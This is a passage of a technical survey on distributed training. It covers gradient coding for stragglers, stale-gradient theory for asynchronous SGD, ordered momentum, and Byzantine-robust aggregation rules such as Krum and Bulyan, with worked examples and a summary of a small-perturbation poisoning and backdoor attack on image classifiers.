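\text{worker 3 missing:}\quad & 2m_1 - m_2 = 6 + 2 = 8
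\end{aligned}$$

The code works without identifying late workers in advance. Each worker sends no more data than it would without the code, but it computes twice as much.

Surviving any $s$ missing replies takes at least $s+1$ copies of every shard, because if a shard had only $s$ copies, all the workers holding it could be late. Tandon and colleagues give two schemes that achieve this minimum. In one, the workers form $s+1$ groups and each group covers the whole dataset. With six workers and $s=2$, there are three groups of two, and each worker processes half the data. The other arranges the shards in a circle and gives each worker $s+1$ neighbouring shards. It works even when the workers can't be divided evenly into groups.

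Gradient coding requires more computation per worker than backup workers do. In the exponential example, tolerating any four missing replies would take five copies of each shard, so each worker would compute for 5 seconds instead of 1. Waiting for 96 replies would then take 8.10 seconds, compared with 6.19 seconds to wait for all workers without a code. The code would save time only if each worker's original computation took less than about half a second. Tandon and colleagues likewise found coding most useful when communication was the bottleneck.

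Each worker can process less data if stragglers are slow but still working. Suppose a straggler takes at most $\alpha$ times as long as other workers. Each worker can first process some shards that no other worker has, then some coded ones. By the time a straggler finishes its uncopied shards, the others have finished all of their shards. With three workers, one straggler and $\alpha=2$, each worker processes 4/9 of the data instead of 2/3, but has to send two vectors.

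On a dataset of Amazon employees' access requests, with 10 to 30 cloud machines, gradient coding produced more accurate models than ignoring stragglers. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing data, because Tandon and colleagues used accelerated gradient descent with the code and plain gradient descent without it. They did this because noisy gradients make the accelerated form unstable. Exact gradients therefore allow a faster optimiser, but this advantage matters less in SGD, where sampling makes the gradients noisy anyway.

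Approximate codes use fewer copies and accept some error. *Stochastic Gradient Coding for Straggler Mitigation in Distributed Learning* (Bitar, Wootters and El Rouayheb, 2019) copies each shard to a few workers and ignores late workers. If each shard goes to two workers and each worker independently misses 10% of rounds, a shard is missing in 1% of rounds, instead of 10% with a single copy. Each worker can send half of the shard's gradient, and the server can divide the total by 0.9 to make it correct on average. *Communication-Efficient Approximate Gradient Coding* (Munim and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proves that rescaling makes the total correct on average for a large class of codes that also shorten the vectors workers send. Among exact codes, *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding* (2026) develops a binary version of the circular scheme.

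All these codes need an operator who can place copies of the data, so they do not suit federated learning.

### Correcting wrong replies takes more copies

Suppose worker 2 in the three-worker example sends 4 instead of -2. The three pairs of messages now give sums of 14, 8 and 2. The server can detect an error because correct messages satisfy $m_1 = m_2 + m_3$, but it cannot identify the faulty worker. A single false message from any of the three could have broken the equation.

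*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved that recovering the exact sum despite $s$ wrong replies requires at least $2s+1$ copies of each shard. With only $2s$ copies, $s$ workers could report one value and $s$ another, and the server could not tell which was right. Tolerating $s$ missing replies requires only $s+1$ copies. One wrong reply therefore requires three copies instead of two, and 20 require 41 instead of 21. With three workers and one wrong reply, every worker would have to process the entire dataset, so distributing the work would save no time.

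DRACO achieves the minimum in two ways. One version puts workers in groups of $2s+1$, has every worker in a group compute the same sum, and takes a majority vote. This requires honest workers to return identical vectors, so rounding must not differ between machines. The other version arranges the shards in a circle and uses a Fourier transform to locate the wrong replies.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested DRACO on 45 workers, five of which sent a false constant vector in each round. They compared it with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the workers' vectors. For ResNet-152, a large image classifier, the average times per update in seconds were:

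| Method | Computing | Communication | Encoding and decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, which is not robust | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 254 |
| DRACO, majority vote | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68 |
| DRACO, circular code | 23.1 | 39.4 | 12.6 | 75 |

DRACO was nearly four times as fast as the geometric median, mostly because the server took so long to compute the median. A robust rule that is faster to compute would narrow or reverse that lead. DRACO's more lasting advantage is that it produces the same model as training without an attack, even when workers' shards differ.

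A server that can compute a few gradients itself needs fewer copies. In *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024), the server looks for two workers that report different sums for the same data. It asks both for the sum over half the data, then a quarter, and so on, until it finds a single example on which they disagree. It then computes that example's gradient itself, which exposes at least one of the two as malicious. This requires only $s+1$ copies and at most $s$ gradients computed on the server, but each request adds another wait for replies. With $s+u$ copies, the scheme can also tolerate $u-1$ stragglers.

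### Combining copies with a robust rule

Recent work uses copies of the data to bring honest workers' results closer together, and relies on a robust aggregation rule to handle the remaining errors. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025) gives workers overlapping sets of shards, and each worker combines the gradients of its shards into one vector. The overlap makes the honest vectors more alike, so malicious vectors are harder to disguise.

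Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, calculate the effect for their method, LAD. Let $\beta^2$ be an upper limit on the average squared distance between one shard's gradient and the mean over all $n$ shards. If each worker averages $d$ shards chosen at random in each round, the expected squared distance of an honest message from that mean is at most

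$$\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}\,\beta^2.$$

With 100 shards and $d=20$, this is about $0.04\beta^2$, a twenty-fifth of its value at $d=1$. In a test with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, LAD with 20 gradients per worker came very close to DRACO, which needed 41. The test was a linear regression with 100 parameters and one example per shard, so it is weak evidence about large neural networks. LAD also requires every worker to store the whole dataset, and its server waits for every reply, so it does not deal with stragglers.

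### dSTAR: filtering the fastest replies

Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock (2024), in *dSTAR*, keep the speed of backup workers but check each gradient before counting it. The server holds some trusted data and uses it to compute its own gradient $g_v$ in each round. When a worker's gradient $g_i$ arrives, the server calculates

$$s_i = \frac{\|g_i-g_v\|^2}{\|g_v\|}, \qquad d_i = \frac{\langle g_i, g_v\rangle}{\|g_v\|^2}.$$

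The value $s_i$ measures how far a worker's gradient is from the server's own, and $d_i$ measures how well their directions agree. The server accepts the gradient if $s_i$ is small enough and $d_i$ is large enough. It updates the model with the average of the first $k$ gradients it accepts. To set the two limits, the server waits for every worker in the first round and compares the median of their gradients with its own gradient.

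Yan and colleagues simulated 25 workers, 35% of which were Byzantine and replied much faster than the honest ones, with $k=8$. A dSTAR round averaged 3.79 seconds, against 7.62 for rules that wait for every worker. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, dSTAR reached about 91% accuracy under each of two attacks, while plain averaging reached 94% without an attack. Two rules that wait for every worker reached 92% and 93% under one attack, but only 47% and 41% under the other. dSTAR's advantage in accuracy is that it stays accurate under both attacks, though it loses about three points when there is no attack.

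The filter divides a squared distance by $\|g_v\|$ only once, which does not cancel the scale of the gradients. As gradients shrink during training, a fixed limit on $s_i$ therefore allows deviations that are larger relative to the true gradient. Under the waiting rule, a single silent worker can block the first round, and in any later round where fewer than eight gradients pass the filter, the server goes back to waiting for all 25 workers. An engineer using dSTAR would still need to add a deadline.

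## Using gradients computed on an old version of the model

A server that updates the model whenever a gradient arrives will receive some gradients computed on earlier versions. It can apply them in full, scale them down, collect several before each update, or discard the oldest. This section assumes that every worker is honest, so errors in a gradient come only from delay and sampling noise.

### How wrong an old gradient can be

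Most of the theory assumes that the loss is smooth, which means that for some constant $L$ and any two models $x$ and $y$,

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|.$$

If $x$ is the current model and $y$ is the version the worker received, the left side is the error of the stale gradient, so that error is at most $L$ times the distance the model has moved since then. In the first section's example, $L$ is 1, the model had moved a distance of 11, and the error of worker C's gradient was also 11.

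How far the model moves depends on the learning rate $\eta$, the delay $\delta$ and the gradients the server applies. If no gradient is longer than $G$, the model moves at most $\eta\delta G$ and the error is at most $L\eta\delta G$. These bounds are loose when the gradients are mostly sampling noise, because noise partly cancels. *Ringmaster ASGD* (Maranjyan, Tyurin and Richtárik, 2025) therefore bounds the movement due to the true gradients and the movement due to noise separately. The first can grow in proportion to the delay, but the second grows only with its square root, so noise alone typically moves the model ten times as far in 100 updates as in one.

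### Longer delays require a lower learning rate

Take the loss $f(x)=x^2/2$ again, and let every gradient have the same delay $\tau$. The update is then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,x_{t-\tau}.$$

Trying a solution of the form $x_t=z^t$ gives $z^{\tau+1}-z^\tau+\eta=0$. The model settles at the minimum only if every solution $z$, including complex ones, has absolute value below 1. As $\eta$ rises from zero, the first solutions to reach absolute value 1 are $z=e^{\pm i\theta}$ with $\theta=\pi/(2\tau+1)$. At that point $\eta=|z-1|=2\sin(\theta/2)$, so training is stable only if

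$$\eta < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4\tau+2}\right).$$

| Delay $\tau$ | Learning rate must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.016 |

Four equally fast workers that take turns produce a delay of 3 updates. With a learning rate of 0.5, a model that starts at 8 overshoots to -10, swings back to 12, then to -14.25, and never settles.

*At Stability's Edge* (2019) derives this limit for a minimum of any curvature $a$, with $a\eta$ in place of $\eta$. It also reports numerical evidence that when delays are random, the learning rate must shrink in inverse proportion to the average delay. The one-dimensional case has broader relevance because smooth convex losses are close to quadratic near their minimum, which *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) gives as a reason for studying fixed delays on quadratics.

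The lower limit on the learning rate slows training less than the table suggests. Eleven equally fast workers have a delay of 10, so each asynchronous update must use a learning rate below 0.15, while a synchronous server could go up to 2. But the asynchronous server makes eleven updates in the time the synchronous one makes one, so its learning rates over that time can add up to almost $11\times0.15$, or about 1.6.

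### Giving older gradients less weight

When delays vary, a learning rate low enough for the oldest gradients is needlessly low for the fresh ones. The server can instead multiply each gradient by a weight $\Lambda(\delta)$ that falls as the delay $\delta$ grows. Two common choices are $1/(1+\delta)$ and $e^{-\alpha\delta}$, where a larger $\alpha$ makes the second weight fall faster.

| Delay | Inverse | Exponential, $\alpha=0.2$ | Exponential, $\alpha=0.5$ |
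|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |
| 40 | 0.024 | 0.0003 | 0.000000002 |

Damaskinos and colleagues compared these functions in 2018 as part of Kardam, whose filters a later section covers. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes, and simulated delays with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4. Without weighting the gradients, training diverged. Training was faster with the exponential function at $\alpha=0.2$ than with the inverse function, but it was slow at $\alpha=0.5$, which gave many gradients almost no weight. When they simulated much longer delays, the inverse function did better than the exponential with $\alpha=0.2$, whose weights had become tiny. The right function therefore depends on the expected delays.

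The experiment is weaker evidence for weighting itself. At a delay of 12, the inverse function divides a gradient by 13, so the weighted runs also took far smaller steps than the unweighted one. A lower learning rate for every gradient might also have prevented the divergence. The convergence theorem in the same paper does not settle the question, because it divides the learning rate by the total weight of the gradients in each update, which cancels the weight when an update uses a single gradient.

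In more recent theoretical work, *Asynchronous Heavy-Tailed Optimization* (2026) finds no gain from weighting when all delays are equal. When they are unequal, weighting allows training to converge even if delays have no upper limit, and even if the sampling noise has infinite variance.

### Why one very late gradient does little harm

Older guarantees for asynchronous SGD depended on the maximum delay $\tau_{\max}$. The proofs needed a limit on the error of every gradient, and the simplest way to get one was to treat each gradient as though it were as late as the latest. To bring the squared gradient norm down to $\varepsilon$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best such bound required, up to constants,

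$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\tau_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\ \text{updates.}$$

*Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues, 2022) shows how misleading this can be. Suppose one worker takes a microsecond to compute a gradient and another takes a second. The slow worker's gradients arrive a million updates late, which makes the second term a million times larger than without delay, even though 99.9999% of the updates use a fresh gradient.

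The average delay is a better measure, and it cannot be large. Each update the server makes adds one to the delay of every gradient that the other $n-1$ workers are still computing. So after $T$ updates the delays add up to $(n-1)T$, including those of unfinished gradients. The first section's example had three workers and six updates, so the total should be 12. The delays in its table add up to 8, and the other 4 come from the gradients still unfinished at the end, where B's was three updates old and C's was one.

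*Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning* (Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi, 2022) bases its proof on this link between the average delay and the number of active workers. At most half of the gradients can have a delay above twice the average. If the server drops those, the older bound applies to the rest with $2(n-1)$ in place of the maximum delay. (The paper's proof sketch sets the cutoff at the average itself, but more than half of the gradients can be above that. For example, delays of 0, 3, 3 and 3 average 2.25, and three of the four are higher. Doubling the cutoff fixes this.) The server can also keep late gradients and apply them with a smaller learning rate. With $n$ workers always busy, the paper's rule uses the normal learning rate for delays up to $n$ and a rate below $1/(4L\delta)$ for any longer delay $\delta$.

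| Learning rate | What replaces $\tau_{\max}$ in the bound | Value for the microsecond and one-second workers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, older analyses | Nothing | 1,000,000 |
| Fixed, Koloskova and colleagues | $\sqrt{\text{average delay}\times\text{maximum delay}}$ | About 1,000 |
| Delay-dependent, Koloskova and colleagues | Average delay | About 1 |
| Delay-dependent, Mishchenko and colleagues | Number of workers | 2 |

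Mishchenko and colleagues reach their result by a different route. They imagine a second copy of the model that receives each gradient as soon as a worker starts computing it. The real model differs from this virtual one only by the gradients still in progress, and there are never more than $n-1$ of them, however old they are. If no gradient is longer than $G$, the two models stay within $(n-1)\eta G$ of each other, and a fixed learning rate is enough. Without a limit on the length of gradients, their rule for a run of $K$ updates is

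$$\eta_t=\min\left\{\frac{1}{4L(\delta_t+1)},\ \frac{1}{2nL},\ \sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{KL\sigma^2}}\right\},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the initial loss and its minimum. In the first section's example this caps the learning rate at 1/6, and at 1/20 for C's gradient. The learning rate of 0.5, with which asynchronous training lost to synchronous training, was far too high.

Under this rule the expected squared gradient norm is, up to a constant, at most

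$$\frac{nL\Delta}{K}+\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta\sigma^2}{K}}.$$

Only the first term reflects asynchrony, and it shrinks faster than the second, so over a long run the delays barely weaken the guarantee. A synchronous server has the same guarantee after using $K$ gradients but takes longer to collect them. With workers that need 2, 5 and 7 seconds per gradient, an asynchronous server receives about twice as many gradients per second as a synchronous one. This comparison is based on guarantees, so the actual difference on a given task may be smaller or larger.

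*Faster Stochastic Optimization with Arbitrary Delays via Asynchronous Mini-Batching* (2024) proves that with a fixed learning rate, the error itself grows with the maximum delay for some smooth losses and patterns of delay, so a delay-dependent learning rate is not just a convenience for the proofs.

### Discarding gradients past a threshold

Even the improved guarantees can get worse as an operator adds slow workers, because the bound grows with $n$. Maranjyan and colleagues' method, Ringmaster ASGD, avoids this with a threshold $R$. If an arriving gradient has a delay below $R$, the server applies it at the full learning rate. Otherwise the server ignores it and sends the worker the current model. In a variant, the server tells workers to abandon a gradient once its delay reaches $R$, so they don't finish useless work. With $R=1$ the server accepts only gradients computed on the current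 model, and with no threshold the method is ordinary asynchronous SGD.

The recommended threshold is

$$R=\max\left\{1,\left\lceil\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil\right\},$$

which does not depend on how fast the workers are. The reason is that noise already forces the server to take small steps. Suppose $\sigma^2=100$ and the target is $\varepsilon=1$, so $R=100$. The noise requires a learning rate of at most $1/(400L)$, while delays below 100 would allow $1/(200L)$, so accepting them does not slow each step. The guaranteed number of updates is

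$$\frac{8RL\Delta}{\varepsilon}+\frac{16\sigma^2L\Delta}{\varepsilon^2},$$

or $2{,}400\,L\Delta$ in this case. Accepting only fresh gradients would lower it to $1{,}608\,L\Delta$ but waste most of the workers' effort. A threshold of 10,000 would raise it to $81{,}600\,L\Delta$.

Maranjyan and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, no asynchronous method can guarantee a shorter training time, even if workers speed up, slow down or disappear during the run. The threshold has roughly the same effect as choosing the best group of fast workers, but the server doesn't need to know which workers those are. Suppose there are 10,000 workers and worker $i$ needs $\sqrt{i}$ seconds per gradient. With the same noise and target, the guaranteed time is shortest when about 110 of the fastest workers take part. Asynchronous SGD that uses all 10,000 workers, with a delay-dependent learning rate,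 has a guaranteed time nearly five times as long.

In a simulation with 6,174 workers, where worker $i$ needed roughly $i$ seconds, Ringmaster ASGD was faster than a method with a delay-dependent learning rate on a quadratic loss with 1,729 parameters. It also did better on a small neural network that classified handwritten digits. It beat Rennala SGD, an earlier method with the same optimal guarantee, in which the server collects a batch of gradients for the current model and discards all others. None of these tests used a large model or a real cluster. Maranjyan and colleagues chose the threshold by trying several values. An engineer would probably have to do the same, because $\sigma^2$ is unknown and changes during training.

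### Collecting updates in a buffer

*Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2021) introduced FedBuff for training on phones. The server adds each arriving update to a buffer and immediately gives a new task to an available phone, so the number of phones at work stays constant. When the buffer holds a set number of updates, the server combines them into a single change to the model, so the model changes less often. As *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) points out, FedBuff with a buffer of one is ordinary asynchronous SGD.

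With 1,000 phones computing gradients, a buffer of ten reduces the average delay from 999 updates to about 100, but this does not by itself make the gradients more accurate. If the server averages the ten gradients and multiplies the learning rate by ten to keep training equally fast, the model moves about as far as before while a phone is computing, and the bound on the error is the same.

FedBuff's clearer benefit is privacy. It works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of several updates to the server. Secure aggregation is impossible if the server applies updates one at a time. In tests, FedBuff was also up to 3.3 times as efficient as FedAsync, an earlier asynchronous method.

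FedBuff's original guarantee required a limit on the length of gradients and depended on the maximum delay. *Unbounded Gradients in Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (Toghani and Uribe, 2022) removed the need for that limit. The original proof also assumed that each phone is equally likely to be the next to finish. Koloskova and colleagues call this unrealistic, since the server controls which phones start but not which finish.

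### When workers hold different data

Ringmaster ASGD and the results in the table above assume that all workers draw on the same data. If they don't, a fast worker's data influence the model more than a slow worker's. Mishchenko and colleagues give an extreme case in which only one worker has a nonzero loss. If that worker is so slow that it sends only one gradient, no method can learn much.

They therefore assume that no worker's true gradient is ever further than $\zeta$ from the average over all workers. Their guarantee then has an extra term proportional to $\zeta^2$, which does not shrink with more training. If an operator shuffles a large dataset and divides it among the workers, $\zeta^2$ is small and falls as each worker's share grows. It may be large if the workers are phones in different countries.

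Koloskova and colleagues remove this error floor by having the server assign work at random. After each update, the server picks one of the workers, including busy ones, and sends it the current model. Tasks queue up at slow workers, but over time every worker computes about the same number of gradients. Their proof still assumes a limit on how much the workers' gradients differ, and also that a worker's average delay does not depend on how often the server picks it. The method needs a fixed learning rate, because one that falls with delay would again favour fast workers, a bias discussed in a later section.

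Random assignment makes asynchronous training slower, because the slowest worker gets as many tasks as the fastest, but it can still be much faster than synchronous rounds. Koloskova and colleagues consider 1,000 workers, of which 900 need 10 seconds per gradient and 100 need 60. With ten tasks in progress at a time, ten gradients take 15 seconds on average. A synchronous round with ten randomly chosen workers takes over 42 seconds on average, because it usually has to wait for at least one slow worker. *Optimization Trade-offs in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2026) shows that the time and energy needed to reach a target depend on the average delay, so an operator who adjusts how tasks are assigned should monitor it.

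### Momentum keeps old gradients in use

In practice, most training adds momentum to SGD. The server keeps a running sum $u$ of past gradients and moves the model by that sum:

$$u_{t+1}=\beta u_t+\eta g_t,\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t-u_{t+1}.$$

With the common momentum coefficient $\beta=0.9$, a gradient moves the model by $\eta g$ at first, then by $0.9\,\eta g$, then $0.81\,\eta g$, and so on, for a total of $10\,\eta g$. In asynchronous training, an out-of-date gradient gets the same weights as a new one, so it keeps moving the model as it becomes even more out of date.

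Shi, Yang and Li (2024), in *Ordered Momentum for Asynchronous SGD*, propose OrMo, which arranges gradients by the model version that produced them instead of by when they arrive. With $n$ workers, the gradients computed on versions 1 to $n$ form one group, those on versions $n+1$ to $2n$ the next, and so on. Each time a new group begins, the server moves the model by $\beta u$ and multiplies the sum by $\beta$, so older groups count for less. A gradient from the newest group enters at full weight. One that belongs $j$ groups back enters the sum with weight $\beta^j$, and the server immediately makes up for the steps it missed by moving the model by

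$$(1+\beta+\dots+\beta^j)\,\eta g.$$

For example, a gradient two groups late moves the model by $2.71\,\eta g$ on arrival and enters the sum with weight 0.81, which adds another $7.29\,\eta g$ over time. The total is still $10\,\eta g$, and the gradient's influence ends when it would have without the delay. A very late gradient therefore causes one large jump. A variant, OrMo-DA, limits this by lowering the learning rate when the delay exceeds $2n$.

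Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with one worker in 16 running ten times slower than the others. The average test accuracies over five runs were:

| Method | 16 workers | 64 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous SGD without momentum | 89.7% | 83.9% |
| Asynchronous SGD with ordinary momentum | 73.2% | 68.8% |
| OrMo | 91.0% | 87.8% |
| OrMo-DA | 91.3% | 88.1% |

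Ordinary momentum lowered accuracy unevenly across runs. With 16 workers, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 31.6 points. Four runs near 89% and one at 10%, the accuracy of guessing, would produce that spread, so an engineer who tested it once could easily have missed the problem. On CIFAR-100, ordinary momentum was about as accurate as training without momentum. OrMo was up to eight times as fast as synchronous training with momentum when some workers were slow, and more than twice as fast when all had similar speeds.

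Shi and colleagues also gave the first guarantee for asynchronous SGD with momentum that does not depend on the maximum delay, but it assumes that workers share the same data. *Bringing Order to Asynchronous SGD* (Dahan, Reshef and colleagues, 2026) extends ordered momentum to delays that depend on the data. Mishchenko and colleagues had to rule out such delays because their delay-dependent learning rate would systematically give less weight to examples that take longer to process. For smooth convex losses, the 2026 result is the first convergence guarantee under data-dependent delays, and its main noise term does not grow with the number of workers.

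## Choosing a robust aggregation rule

Delay-dependent learning rates and thresholds deal with honest workers that are late, but not with workers that send wrong gradients on time. The server needs a robust aggregation rule to handle those. Researchers designed most of these rules for synchronous training, and the asynchronous methods build on them.

### What counts as robust

Ideally the server would average the honest gradients and ignore the rest, but it doesn't know which ones are honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, therefore define robustness by how close a rule comes to that average. Let $\delta$ be the Byzantine share of the workers. Suppose that honest inputs are independent and that the expected squared distance between any two of them is at most $\rho^2$. A rule is $(\delta_{\max},c)$-robust if, for every share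 $\delta$ up to $\delta_{\max}$, its output $\hat{x}$ satisfies

$$E\|\hat{x}-\bar{x}\|^2 \le c\,\delta\rho^2,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the honest inputs. The limit $\delta_{\max}$ is the rule's breakdown point, and a smaller $c$ means a more accurate rule.

This definition is strict. With no Byzantine workers, the permitted error is zero, so the rule must return the plain mean. But no rule can guarantee an error much below $\delta\rho^2$, because honest inputs may include rare large values. If a share $\delta$ of the inputs lies about $\rho/\sqrt{\delta}$ away from the others, those inputs move the mean by $\sqrt{\delta}\,\rho$, and the server has no way to distinguish honest inputs of this kind from Byzantine ones. Adding workers does not reduce this error if the Byzantine share stays the same.

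### Seven rules and one example

The table lists the aggregation rules that engineers are most likely to encounter, where $n$ is the number of workers, $f$ is the maximum number of Byzantine workers, and $d$ is the number of model parameters.

| Rule | What the server does | Approximate cost per update | Byzantine workers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the median of each parameter separately | $nd$ | Fewer than half |
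| Trimmed mean | Drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest | $nd\log n$ | Fewer than half |
| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors | $nd$ per iteration, for several iterations | Fewer than half |
| Krum | Scores each vector by its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and returns the one with the lowest total | $n^2(d+\log n)$ | $n\ge 2f+3$ |
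| Multi-Krum | Averages the $m$ vectors with the lowest Krum scores | $n^2d$ | $n\ge 2f+3$ |
| Bulyan | Selects vectors with a rule such as Krum, then averages the values of each parameter that lie nearest the median | $n^2d$ | $n\ge 4f+3$ |
| Centred clipping | Starts from an anchor, shortens every long difference from it, and moves by the average difference | $nd$ per pass | Up to 10% in the original proof |

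These limits apply to the number of replies the server receives. If the server can wait for only $n-f$ replies, as on an asynchronous network, Krum needs at least $3f+3$ workers and Bulyan at least $5f+3$.

Krum scores each vector by its distance to only its nearest neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues explain that if the server instead chose the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, two Byzantine workers could together control the choice. That vector is always the one nearest the overall mean, so one worker can send a huge value that drags the mean away, and the other can send the new mean.

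In an example with seven workers and a single parameter, the five honest workers send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.02, and two Byzantine workers each send 10. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its $7-2-2=3$ nearest neighbours. For 0.9 these are 1.0, 0.7 and 1.1, which give a score of $0.01+0.04+0.04=0.09$. The scores of 1.0 and 1.1 are 0.11 and 0.14, and each 10 scores about 153. Krum returns 0.9 because it has the lowest score.

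Centred clipping moves the anchor $v$ to

$$v+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the clipping radius. With an anchor of 1 and a radius of 0.5, the honest differences are -0.3, -0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and the server cuts each difference of 9 to 0.5. The sum is 1.1, so the anchor moves by $1.1/7$, to 1.16. No worker can move the result by more than $\tau/n$, or about 0.07.

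| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 3.59 | 2.57 |
| Median (coordinate-wise or geometric) | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two at each end | 1.17 | 0.15 |
| Krum | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=3$ | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Centred clipping | 1.16 | 0.14 |

Bulyan is absent because it needs 11 workers to tolerate two faults. The average squared distance between two honest values here, $\rho^2$, is about 0.134, and $\delta$ is 2/7, so $\delta\rho^2$ is about 0.04. Every robust rule has a squared error below $\delta\rho^2$, while the plain mean's is 172 times as large as $\delta\rho^2$. One example is not enough to rank the rules, and their order changes with the attack.

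The result of centred clipping depends on its anchor. From an anchor of 0, the first pass reaches only 0.5 and the second 0.94. By default the server uses the previous round's output as the anchor, which works well as long as the gradient changes slowly.

### Many parameters and uneven noise

In a model with a million parameters, a wrong gradient can do much damage without being unusually far from the others, which isn't possible with only one parameter. If honest gradients have noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, two of them are typically $\sqrt{2d}\,\sigma$ apart, or about $1{,}400\sigma$ when $d$ is a million. A vector that equals the honest mean except for an error of $1{,}000\sigma$ in one parameter is no further from the honest vectors than they are from each other, so Krum can select it.

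Bulyan addresses this weakness. It first runs Krum repeatedly, selecting and removing one vector each time, until it has $n-2f$ vectors. For each parameter, it then averages the $n-4f$ selected values nearest the median, which excludes an extreme value even if the rest of the vector looks normal. *FedGraM* (2025) gives these counts, whereas *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses $n-2f-2$ and $n-4f-2$. With 11 workers and two faults, the first version averages three values per parameter and the second keeps only one, so an engineer comparing published results needs to know which version produced them.

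Rules that treat each parameter separately have a different problem in high dimensions, where small errors in each parameter add up. If we assume only that the noise has bounded variance in every direction, the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean is $\sqrt{d}$ times the best achievable for a model with $d$ parameters, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022).

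Stronger assumptions about the noise give better guarantees. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, study workers that each hold $N$ fixed examples from the same distribution. For strongly convex losses, which curve upward at least as fast as some quadratic, they show that no method can guarantee an error in the final model below about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\delta+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

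leaving aside the dependence on $d$. The trimmed mean achieves this when extreme gradients are sufficiently rare. The median achieves it when the noise is not too skewed and each worker has at least about as many examples as there are workers. With 100 workers, 10% of them Byzantine, the two terms in the brackets are equal. With 10,000 workers and the same share, they are 0.1 and 0.01, so further workers hardly help.

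Robust rules can fail without any attack if the noise is uneven. Karimireddy and colleagues describe an odd number of workers whose gradients are +1 or -1 with equal probability. The true gradient is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or -1, however many workers there are. In another example, the noise has a long tail on one side, with a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26, so the median stays wrong even with unlimited data.

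Karimireddy and colleagues also trained a handwritten-digit classifier on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. With one example per gradient and no Byzantine workers, the medians stopped at 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this limit. A later section covers the loss of honest minorities more fully. Karimireddy and colleagues think the median and Krum may be good enough for image classification with large batches, where the noise is close to a normal distribution, but they advise caution with small batches, imbalanced data and language tasks.

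### Attacks that hide in the noise

If the two Byzantine workers in the example send 1.35 instead of 10, their values fall within the honest range, so no test based on a single round can identify them as outliers. Krum returns 1.35 because the two values match each other and are close to 1.4, which gives them the lowest score. Its error rises from 0.12 to 0.33, even though the attackers' values are far less extreme. The median stays at 1.10, and the plain mean, at 1.11, is nearly as accurate.

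In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) attack training with Byzantine workers that all shift many parameters slightly in the same direction, keeping within the spread of the honest updates. The attackers don't need to see what the honest workers send, because they can estimate the mean and spread from their own data. In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, 20% of the workers were Byzantine and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy.

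| Rule | Accuracy lost, as a share of 59.6% | Remaining accuracy, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Every robust rule did worse than plain averaging, which dilutes the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. Krum's result is almost the same as the 20.9% the model reached when all the workers applied the shift, as you would expect if Krum kept selecting a malicious vector. Bulyan did poorly because its first stage discards honest vectors. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, that stage keeps 27 vectors, so the Byzantine share can rise from 24% to 44%. Baruch and colleagues also used small shifts to plant a backdoor that made the model misclassify images containing a chosen pattern. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on over 80% of these images under each of the three robust rules, but on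 only 7% under plain averaging.

Testing an aggregation rule against large, obvious faults gives little evidence about how it handles small, coordinated ones. Plain averaging is still unsafe, because a single malicious worker can set the mean to any value.

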